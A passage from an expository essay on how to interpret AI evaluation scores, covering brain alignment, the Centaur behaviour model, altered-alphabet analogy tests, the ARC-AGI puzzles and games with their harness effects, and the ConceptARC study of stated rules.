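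It is also unclear how much a high brain score means. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) finds that vision models match the brain best in the regions where different people's responses to a scene are most alike. This fits the view that a few coarse dimensions account for much of the match. If so, a network could score well by separating faces from landscapes, for example, while processing the details differently from the brain. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) argues that high scores may not be enough to infer similarity, and warns that larger models could predict neurons' activity better while working less like the brain. It calls for stricter criteria, including experiments that test causes. A weighted sum fitted to the data is useful for prediction, but the fitting may hide important differences in how the model and the brain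 work.

### Predicting people's choices with Centaur

Centaur is an attempt to match human behaviour across psychology as a whole. In *Centaur* (2024), later published in *Nature*, Binz, Akata and colleagues tuned a language model from Meta's Llama family to predict what participants in experiments would do. They wrote out 160 experiments as text, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people. A typical text might describe two slot machines with unknown payouts and list a participant's choices and winnings so far, and the model has to predict the next choice.

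Centaur's score depends on how much probability it gave to the choice the participant made, even if that choice was poor, which makes the score very different from a measure of accuracy. A program that always picked the better slot machine would win more money than most people but would predict their choices poorly.

Binz and colleagues report that Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than existing cognitive models, which psychologists usually write for one kind of task. It also did well when they changed an experiment's cover story or structure, and in some entirely new kinds of task. After the tuning, its internal activity was also more closely related to human brain activity. The results on altered experiments are the most impressive, because a model that had only memorised how participants behaved in one experiment should do badly when that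 experiment changes.

Critics have asked whether Centaur understands what participants in an experiment are told to do. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the task instructions, or replaced them with an instruction to give the same answer every time. A system that followed the new instruction would have stopped predicting the original participants' choices, but on some tasks Centaur still predicted them better than the cognitive models did. It could have done this by using patterns in the choices, such as people's tendency to repeat an option that has just been rewarded. The test shows that good predictions are weak evidence that Centaur has understood a task, though it doesn't show that instructions never affect the model.

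In their critique, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested whether Centaur has human limits. In a short-term memory test, it could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven. Limited memory explains much of human behaviour, so a model without this limit is very unlikely to make choices the way people do, however well it predicts theirs.

A defender of Centaur could call these tests unfair because the model never trained on experiments with absurd orders or enormous strings of digits. People also behave oddly in unfamiliar situations. This defence is reasonable for a tool that predicts ordinary experiments, but less convincing for a model whose makers say it can simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be written in words. A person would have no difficulty following such an order the first time they received it.

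Binz and colleagues have a better answer to the complaint about theory, because they also use Centaur to improve theories. If Centaur predicts choices that a simple theory gets wrong, those choices can't be random, and psychologists can examine them for a pattern that the theory missed. Centaur doesn't have to work like a person to show how much of people's behaviour is predictable in this way. The explanation then comes from the simpler theory, which psychologists can read and test.

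### Whether machines should make human mistakes

When a model gives the same answers as people, that is some evidence that they share a process. The evidence is stronger if the model also matches people's errors and limits, and if the match holds in situations it wasn't trained on. Neither vision networks nor Centaur has passed all of these tests. But a psychologist who wants to explain human behaviour has much more reason to care about this than an engineer who wants the most accurate classifier possible.

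For an engineer, different mistakes can even be an advantage. Two systems that are each 90 per cent accurate are both wrong on only one photograph in 100 if their errors are unrelated, but on seven if κ is 0.67. The first pair therefore works much better together, as long as someone can work out which system is right when they disagree. For the same reason, a hospital that uses a program to double-check a radiologist would prefer one that misses different tumours. Human ways of seeing may also be wrong for some images. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for medical images relied most on colour and that those for satellite images relied more on texture, so training them to favour shape could make them worse.

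Likeness to people matters more when a person has to supervise the machine. Supervisors tend to expect errors on pictures that look difficult to them, such as a blurred photograph or a rare breed of dog. They are unlikely to double-check a clear photograph of a familiar object just because it has a colour filter, yet filters caused about one in eight of GoogLeNet's errors. Supervisors can use an accuracy score to estimate how many mistakes to expect, but they also need to know which pictures to check.

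## Analogy tests: human-level scores and altered questions

Researchers can also test what an accuracy score reflects by changing the questions and checking whether the score stays the same. Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) that OpenAI's GPT-3 matched or beat university students on most of their tests of reasoning by analogy. Psychologists consider analogy problems an unusually good measure of the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. The paper appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023 and started a dispute about what the scores meant.

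One test used letter strings, a kind of puzzle that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed for studying how people make analogies. If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, as in the example. Harder puzzles add differences between the example and the target, such as doubled letters (i i j j k k l l) or reversed order (l k j i), so the solver has to work out what the corresponding change would be.

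Webb and colleagues compared GPT-3 with students on several kinds of analogy problem. On one set of puzzles, GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were about 1.8 times those of 57 students, and it tended to do worse on the same kinds of puzzle as they did. Webb and colleagues invented another set, number puzzles modelled on a well-known intelligence test called Raven's matrices, so that the puzzles could not have been in GPT-3's training data. GPT-3 scored above the average of 40 students on every type, although the best student made no mistakes. Students did clearly better than GPT-3 at analogies between stories. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to solve new analogy problems.

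### Reordering the alphabet

Hofstadter wrote about letter-string puzzles in 1985, so a model's training text could have included similar puzzles, and the model could have answered by resemblance to them. Hodel and West's *Response* (2023) disputed the claim of a general ability, and its tests included puzzles with a shuffled alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell then ran a larger, more systematic set of tests in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024).

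Suppose a shuffled alphabet has b f z t n as its 6th to 10th letters and p d i c s as its 21st to 25th. If b f z t changes to b f z n, what does p d i c change to? As in the original analogy, the last letter is replaced by the next one in the alphabet. Here n follows t and s follows c, so the answer is p d i s. Someone who grasped the original analogy should find this one only slightly harder. Testers can also make as many new versions as they like, since 26 letters have about 4 × 10²⁶ possible orders.

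Lewis and Mitchell moved 2 to 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with other symbols, and always showed the solver the new alphabet. They gave 263 people recruited online 14 puzzles each, and also tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75 per cent across all alphabets, including the ordinary one, compared with 49 per cent for GPT-3 and 45 per cent for GPT-4. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did much worse with the altered ones, especially the symbols.

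The gap between people and GPT-4 was narrower on harder puzzles because people struggled too. When the target differed from the example in three ways, people got 26 per cent right and GPT-4 about 20 per cent. The human baseline also differed between the two studies. On the simplest puzzles with the ordinary alphabet, the online participants did better than the students in the original study, perhaps because the two groups were different or the researchers ran the experiments differently.

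Lewis and Mitchell also altered the number puzzles, which they gave to 301 people. In a very easy puzzle, the solver fills in the blank in the rows 2 2 2, 5 5 5 and 6 6 _. In one version, they moved the blank, which had always come last in the original puzzles. In another, they replaced the digits with symbols.

| Per cent correct | Original | Blank moved | Symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
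| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 48.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 47.7 | 79.2 |

Both models beat people on the original puzzles but trailed them by 29 points when the blank was in a different position. Replacing the numbers with symbols made almost no difference, which suggests that the models were not just recalling familiar numbers. The change may have had little effect because the symbol puzzles, unlike the letter strings, did not require the solver to use an unfamiliar order.

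In the story test, 245 people and GPT-4 chose which of two stories was the better analogy to a third. GPT-4 was right on all 18 problems when the correct story came first but on only 13 when it came second. People scored 78 per cent either way. Lewis and Mitchell also rewrote the correct stories so that their sentences no longer ran parallel to those of the third story. GPT-4's score fell from 86 to 72 per cent and people's from 78 to 70, but 18 stories are too few to show whether GPT-4 was really more sensitive to the change.

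Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models might have some capacity for abstract reasoning but often failed on problems unlike those in their training data.

### Counting as an alternative explanation

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) had already replied to Hodel and West and to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell. They argued that solving these puzzles requires converting letters into positions in the shuffled alphabet, which takes exact counting. Language models are known to count badly, so they could fail the puzzles even if they were good at analogies.

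To test this, they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Nobody told it to count, but it typically wrote a program to look up each letter's position. It solved 40 of 60 puzzles that involved steps of one letter and 30 of 60 that involved steps of two. The 99 people who tried the first kind and the 97 who tried the second did about as well, whereas GPT-4 without code did much worse. A second shuffled alphabet gave nearly the same results, so GPT-4 was probably not remembering puzzles that Hodel and West had published.

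Lewis and Mitchell deny that solving the puzzles requires knowing each letter's position in the alphabet. To solve p d i c, one only has to see that s follows c, not that c is the 24th letter. They had also asked the models for the next or previous letter in the altered alphabets. GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly and almost always the previous one. It could solve the ordinary analogy and find the next letter in an altered alphabet, but it often failed when a puzzle required both. Poor counting doesn't explain these failures well, at least for steps of one letter.

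Counting seems to matter more for longer steps. GPT-4 got nine out of ten puzzles wrong in which it had to extend a sequence by jumping two letters. It used code to measure the jump only in the puzzle it got right.

But Webb and colleagues also told the version of GPT-4 without code to give only its answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning at length. Writing out the steps might have helped even if counting was not the difficulty. Testing GPT-4 with written reasoning but no code would have helped to separate these explanations.

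The models' errors also give some clues. Letter-string puzzles have no official right answer, and someone who answers i j k e to the first one may be following the rule "replace the last letter with e". Lewis and Mitchell found that about 39 per cent of the human errors they examined followed an alternative rule like this, compared with 22 per cent of GPT-4's and 6 per cent of GPT-3's. With code, GPT-4's figure rose to 46 per cent. Without it, the models also made mistakes that very few people made. For example, they used the ordinary alphabet instead of the new one, which looks more like a habit from training than a failure to count.

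### Mistaking an obstacle for an inability

Millière and Rathkopf use this dispute to illustrate "auxiliary oversight", their term for assuming that a failure always shows a lack of ability when something unrelated to that ability may have caused it. They accept that people may not number the letters, but argue that people still have to keep track of how many steps to take along the alphabet. People can easily do this by glancing back at the alphabet. Keeping track may be much harder for a language model, so giving both the same questions doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

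A model can also fail because it received less instruction than the people it is compared with. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback that the models had not. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. This objection is weaker against Lewis and Mitchell, because they tried a prompt that resembled the human instructions and included a solved example. The models did worse with it than with the shorter prompt they used for their main results.

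A test may also restrict a model's computation too much. A language model that has to answer at once can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence, but it can do more if it first writes out intermediate results. Lewis and Mitchell left out such methods because they wanted to test the original claim about simple prompts. The limit on sequential steps might explain why GPT-4 could find the next letter and solve the ordinary analogy but not combine the two, and why it improved when Webb and colleagues let it write more.

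A second mistake, which Millière and Rathkopf call "mechanistic chauvinism", is to dismiss a successful method simply because people don't use it. They argue that a network that learns a general procedure for addition can add, even if its procedure differs from ours. Webb and colleagues admit that writing code to find a letter's position isn't a human way to solve a letter-string puzzle. On Millière and Rathkopf's view, this matters less than whether the method works on a wide range of new puzzles.

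GPT-4's method had mixed success by that standard. It worked well for finding the next or previous letter, but GPT-4 solved none of the 20 puzzles in which the intended answer replaced an out-of-order letter, though in 16 of them it followed another valid rule. Lewis and Mitchell also object that Hofstadter's puzzles were meant to reveal general mechanisms of analogy and to leave arithmetic out. If a solver turns the letters into numbers, its success may show skill with number patterns instead. This is a fair objection to using the score as a measure of analogy-making, but it doesn't show that the solver can't make analogies.

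The argument from irrelevant obstacles could excuse almost any failure if nobody had to show that the obstacle was real. The best evidence would come from removing only the obstacle and seeing whether the score recovers. Millière and Rathkopf also want researchers to look inside the model for the mechanism, since neither a success nor a failure alone shows whether the model has the ability being tested.

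### Lessons from horses and infants

Psychologists who study animals and infants have long had to interpret behaviour without being able to ask their subjects about it. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her 2025 lecture, Melanie Mitchell urges AI researchers to borrow these psychologists' methods. Her most important advice is to think of other ways a subject could have produced the same behaviour, then run control experiments to rule them out.

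Her classic example is Clever Hans, a German horse that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. In 1904 official investigators concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst later showed that Hans failed if he couldn't see the questioner's face or if the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans was using tiny changes in the questioner's expression to know when to stop tapping.

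Control experiments can also be wrong. In 2007, researchers showed infants a puppet that struggled to climb a hill while another puppet either helped it up or pushed it down. The infants nearly always reached for the helper, which suggested that they preferred helpful behaviour. In 2012, another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scene. When they made it bounce in the other scene instead, the infants tended to choose the puppet that had pushed it down. One of the 2007 researchers replied in 2015 that the new scenes might have hidden the climber's goal. In 2024, a much larger replication by 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

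Mitchell thinks AI research has too little of this back-and-forth. She also recommends varying the test items, studying errors and publishing negative results. To avoid wrongly denying that a system has an ability, she asks researchers to check whether an unrelated demand caused it to fail. The letter-string dispute went through a few rounds of this back-and-forth, but it stopped before anyone had separated the effect of counting from the effect of writing out the steps.

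### What newer models can do

No published study appears to have tested the leading models of 2025 or 2026 on Lewis and Mitchell's altered letter strings. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, a review from May 2026, still relies on results from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models would probably do much better, because many write out their reasoning before they answer, but the old scores can't confirm this.

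The closest test of somewhat newer models is *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024). It compared 42 children aged seven to nine and 62 adults with four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, on analogies using the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of symbols. According to Lewis and Mitchell's summary, the models did poorly compared with people on the altered versions. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) includes letter strings in its tests of newer, smaller models, but only with the ordinary alphabet.

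Results on other analogy tests are mixed. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025) found that the larger versions of GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 matched or exceeded people on story analogies when the prompt was more detailed. *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, October 2026) reported that a range of language models still trailed people on analogies between situations that look very different but share a structure.

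The most informative results for reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps, come from number puzzles similar to those Lewis and Mitchell altered. *I-RAVEN-X* (Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues, 2025) lengthened the rows from three items to ten and raised the range of values from 10 to 1,000. On the parts of the puzzles that required arithmetic, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 74 to 8 per cent, while the accuracy of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, fell only from 75 to 66 per cent.

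They then added ten irrelevant attributes to each item and blurred the values, giving the correct value a stated probability of only 51 per cent. Either change alone lowered the share of puzzles solved by R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini by at most 20 points. Both together cut it from over 80 per cent to 17 per cent for o3-mini and about 23 per cent for R1, not far above the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing. Camposampiero and colleagues give no human scores for these puzzles, so it isn't clear whether people would have done better.

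## ARC puzzles: measuring how efficiently a system learns

Altered questions can show whether a skill extends to new problems, but not how much practice a system needed to acquire it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that the practice matters more than the skill, because a developer can give a program almost any level of skill at a chosen task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. He proposed instead measuring how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge, which he called skill-acquisition efficiency.

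### Skill relative to knowledge and practice

In simplified form, Chollet's definition is

intelligence = average over many tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is high when the test differs so much from the practice that mastering the practice is not enough to pass. Prior knowledge is the part of the solution the system had before it began to learn, and experience is the relevant information it took in while learning. The full definition also gives more weight to tasks that people value more, and averages over different courses of training.

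Suppose two programs learn an unfamiliar card game and both end up winning 60 per cent of the time, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million. They are equally skilled, but the first would score 100,000 times as high for learning efficiency if neither knew anything useful beforehand and every game supplied the same amount of new information. Block's lookup table would score poorly however good its conversation was, because its makers put in every reply before the test began.

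Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet defines them by the length of the shortest computer program that solves a task, and no general method can find that length. He therefore designed a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), for which every solver should have roughly the same prior knowledge and experience.

In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Melanie Mitchell describes one ARC puzzle. The solver sees three pairs of coloured grids, and in each pair the second grid is a piece of the first. The rule is roughly to cut out whatever lies inside the largest rectangle, and the solver must apply it to a new grid. ARC grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

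The puzzle requires no language, but the solver has to see a patch of cells as a single object, compare the sizes of objects and understand that one thing can be inside another. Chollet based the knowledge this assumes on the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's theory of core knowledge, a small set of concepts about objects, number and space. Mitchell notes that psychologists dispute whether people are born with these concepts. Chollet only needed human solvers to have them, because he wanted people and machines to start from the same knowledge.

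Each puzzle has its own rule and gives only a few examples of it, which limits how much experience a solver can get. Chollet also kept 200 of his 1,000 puzzles secret. If two solvers start with the same knowledge and see the same examples, the one that solves more puzzles is the more efficient learner, so the percentage of puzzles solved can be used in place of Chollet's ratio. The percentage no longer measures efficiency if one of the solvers has already practised on thousands of similar puzzles.

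### The first two versions

Chollet's original puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1, after artificial general intelligence (AGI). Since 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, has run annual contests and tested commercial models. These are some of its results:

| Version | Date | System | Per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3, cheaper setting | 75.7 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3, expensive setting | 87.5 |
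| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4 |

Progress was slow at first. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the foundation, reports that the best of 913 teams in a 2020 contest solved about 20 per cent of the secret puzzles. That team's program simply searched combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse. Chollet said they had taken four years to go from 0 per cent with GPT-3 to 5 per cent with GPT-4o (quoted in Willison, 2024).

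ARC Prize tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3, one of the first reasoning models. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough, marking a qualitative shift in AI capabilities" and denied that brute force alone explained it. However, raising the score from 75.7 to 87.5 per cent took about 172 times as much computing. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, reports that the cheaper setting cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. At 172 times that price, each would cost about $2,900, and Mitchell cites an estimate close to $5,000. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*, the AI researcher Toby Ord pointed out that o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle to get its best score.

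ARC Prize published these costs as a first approximation to efficiency, but they don't measure efficiency as Chollet defines it. A system that thinks for a week about three examples has had no more experience of the puzzle than one that thinks for a second. OpenAI's training of o3 on ARC's public training puzzles is a more serious complication under his definition. The rules allowed this, but it gave o3 more relevant experience than someone seeing the puzzles for the first time.

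In March 2025 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format as its predecessor but requires more steps of reasoning. People take about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. Existing models could solve almost none of the puzzles. eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* lists scores of 0.0 per cent for Claude 3.7 and 1.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. By December, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per puzzle, and Poetiq had reached 54 per cent at $30 per puzzle with a system built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Seven months later ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 90.4 per cent.

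By then the percentage had probably stopped measuring what Chollet intended. The foundation believes that the leading models have been trained, intentionally or not, on a dense sample of possible ARC puzzles. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the reasoning that worked and repeat this millions of times. The foundation's evidence is some reasoning by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive ARC grids as digits, and Gemini correctly wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code.

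This shows that Gemini had been exposed to ARC puzzles before, which is unsurprising because hundreds of them are public. It doesn't show how many invented puzzles Google trained it on, if any, or how much practice raised its score. Without that information, nobody can work out the "experience" term in Chollet's formula, so a score of 90 per cent could come from efficient learning or extensive practice.

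### Counting moves in an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The games come with no instructions, so the player has to discover what the keys do and what counts as winning. Later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

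The score depends on how many actions a player needs, including those spent exploring. For each completed level it is

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the human figure for a level is 10 actions, an AI system that needs 100 scores 1 per cent for that level, and one that needs 20 scores 25 per cent. Systems can earn a small bonus for beating the human figure. Later levels count for more, with the fifth worth five times as much as the first, and uncompleted levels score nothing. In a five-level game, a system that matches the human figure on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40 per cent, while one that finishes every level with twice as many actions as people scores 25 per cent.

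Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The human baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. ARC Prize's claim that people can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore means that at least two testers finished each game, not that a typical person could finish them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the public games that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent.

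Counting actions comes closer to Chollet's definition than percent correct does, because each action gives the player new information about the game. But the count leaves out any practice before the game. It also leaves out thinking, so a model can consider thousands of possible moves before making one, and that counts as a single action. ARC Prize chose to count actions rather than time or computing so that it could compare people and machines on a single scale.

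### One model with two scores

At launch, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July 2026. Anthropic did not explain the gain, and The Decoder suggested that it may have come partly from targeted training. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent, and OpenAI traced much of its difficulty to ARC Prize's harness, the software that passed the game to the model.

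The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could still see its recent moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote only a sixth as much. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses the same settings for every company to make the comparison fair.

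In September ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on 55 games that the public cannot see:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's reasoning and summarise long histories. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines, but concluded that advanced models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

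The choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. It also warns against a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, because the two scores came from different harnesses. In the same harness as Sol, Astra scored 62.7 per cent.

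The same model produced both of Astra's scores, so each score measures the model together with its memory. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness, which is also the better choice for ranking models against each other. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparison with people, because human testers could remember what they were thinking one move earlier, and learning depends on keeping what one has learnt. If OpenAI's estimate is right, even 62.7 per cent is probably more than the average tester would score, because the hidden games are harder than the public ones.

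Some harnesses also supply knowledge of the games. In tests for the foundation, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but left it at 0 per cent on another. Its designers had built it around three public games, so the foundation attributes such gains to human ingenuity. Strands Agents says its own harness raised Opus 5's score to 99.95 per cent. ARC Prize keeps such self-reported scores separate because a program can get 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human moves.

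OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at Astra's launch that people might later say AGI was created at about that time, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI because the ARC games, unlike most of the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while human testers received about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

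### Asking for the rule as well as the grid

An efficient learner may still learn a different rule from the one the puzzle's designer intended. Mitchell's group tested this with ConceptARC, a collection of simpler puzzles introduced in *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023). Each puzzle tests one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", and the set has 480 test grids. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to give each answer and the rule behind it.

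The models received the grids either as digits or as images, with or without the ability to write and run Python code. People recruited online for the 2023 study had seen images and drawn their answers with an editing tool. The team counted only the first attempt at each grid, for people and models alike. At a medium level of reasoning effort, the percentages of correct grids were:

| | Digits | Digits with Python | Images | Images with Python |
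|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | – | – | 73.0 | – |

On accuracy alone, o3 beat people when it received digits and did far worse when it received images, but the stated rules complicate both results. The team sorted these rules by whether they captured the intended concept, fitted the examples in some other way, or did not fit the examples.

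In one puzzle, the solver has to return the colour in the middle of the input. Claude found the colours that occurred least often, sorted them by their code numbers and returned the one with the second-smallest number. This happened to give the right grid, but the code numbers are arbitrary labels. Swapping the numbers for red and green could change the answer Claude's rule gives, even though the puzzle would look the same to a person.

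When the models received the puzzles as digits and could use Python, about 27 per cent of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or wrong rule, as did about 19 per cent of Claude's and 7 per cent of people's. Mitchell's summary is that when the grid was right, models stated the intended rule about 70 per cent of the time and people about 90 per cent. But the figure for people covers only the rules that the team could classify. Roughly 19 per cent of the rules that people gave with correct grids were missing or unclear, so only about 74 per cent of people's correct grids came with a rule that clearly captured the intended concept. If all the unclassified rules were unintended or wrong, people would have done no better than o3. That seems unlikely, but the size of the gap is less certain than it appears from Mitchell's summary.

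The format of the puzzles may explain part of the difference too. A solver given digits can easily notice that 3 is less than 4, but someone shown green and yellow cannot. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might also take shortcuts if they worked from digits, which nobody has tested. They reply that high scores on the digit format have prompted claims that models reason with humanlike abstractions. They say they dispute only the assumption behind those claims, that high performance implies high competence. Their reply answers the claims of humanlike reasoning but leaves open whether models are more prone to shortcuts than people under the same conditions.

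With images, accuracy instead understated the models' abilities. Gemini stated the intended rule for 23.5 per cent of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 5.8 per cent. For o3 with Python, the figures were 40.0 and 29.2 per cent. Low scores on images were partly due to poor perception. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they could recognise a concept and still draw the wrong answer.

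A stated rule is still only indirect evidence of how a model solved a puzzle, because the model could find the answer one way and describe another. Beger and colleagues found that the grid matched the stated rule in over 90 per cent of the cases they checked. But two rules can give the same grid, as Claude's did in the middle-colour puzzle, so a match doesn't prove that the model used the rule it stated. When the team ran 48 test cases three times, a model's rule fell into the same category every time in only about 55 per cent of cases. But the overall rates were stable, so the results are better evidence of a general tendency than of how a model solves any given puzzle.

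A better test of a rule is whether it works on more grids. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best of the openly available models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5 per cent of the grids right, but no model solved all ten grids on as many as 24 per cent of the puzzles. The models may have relied on rules that worked only some of the time, but careless mistakes could produce almost the same figures. A model that found the right rule for 70 per cent of the puzzles and slipped on one grid in ten when applying it would get 63 per cent of the grids right and complete about 24 per cent of the puzzles. Distinguishing the two explanations requires checking whether the wrong answers follow a consistent alternative rule.

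### Better learning or better preparation

One can read the history of ARC as a record of machines getting better at adapting to new problems. The systems solved hidden puzzles and games, so they could not have memorised the answers. The foundation reports that language models without a reasoning stage still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. Exposure to ARC's public puzzles evidently wasn't enough for them to do well, which suggests that reasoning added a real ability. In the games, Astra tracked objects, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation of its own, much as a careful human player might.

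The other reading is that each version became another score to optimise. Scores on the second version rose from near zero to 90 per cent in 16 months, and scores on the third rose from 0.5 to 99.9 per cent in under six months, though the harness also changed. By the end of 2025 all four major American AI companies were publishing ARC scores when they released models, which gave them a strong reason to train for the test. A general ability to learn should also carry over from one version to the next, yet models that had improved greatly at ARC-AGI-2 scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. However, the harness erased the models' reasoning between moves, which weakens this evidence.

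The two readings are compatible, and the results partly support both. Models have become much better at puzzles they haven't seen before, but nobody outside the companies knows how much practice on similar puzzles this took. Chollet's formula counts that practice as experience, so the scores show that models have become more skilled, but not whether they have become more efficient over their whole training. Astra's low action counts are direct evidence of efficiency within a game, but they don't show how it learns. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) argues that even if a model's sequence of actions resembles a person's, the two may not have formed the same abstractions or revised the same hypotheses.

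ARC Prize could better separate preparation from learning by giving existing models, without further training, a new kind of test that their developers could not have anticipated. It would also need to let the models keep their memories from the start. If Astra learnt the new tasks nearly as quickly as first-time human players, extra practice on similar tasks would be a poor explanation for its earlier results. Practice would be the better explanation if Astra's score fell back towards zero and scores recovered only after developers had trained new models.

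## Same answers, different internal representations

Grids, moves and stated rules are all outputs, and two systems can produce identical outputs while working very differently inside. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with two small neural networks that draw the same picture of a skull.

Each network draws the skull one pixel at a time, taking the pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and returning its colour. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the program made a new generation by altering the networks that drew them, occasionally adding neurons. The site set no target. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical long before any of them looked like a skull.

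Kumar and colleagues trained the second network to reproduce the first network's picture. It had the same arrangement of neurons but started with random weights (connection strengths), which they adjusted repeatedly by ordinary gradient descent to reduce the error. The two networks' pictures look identical.

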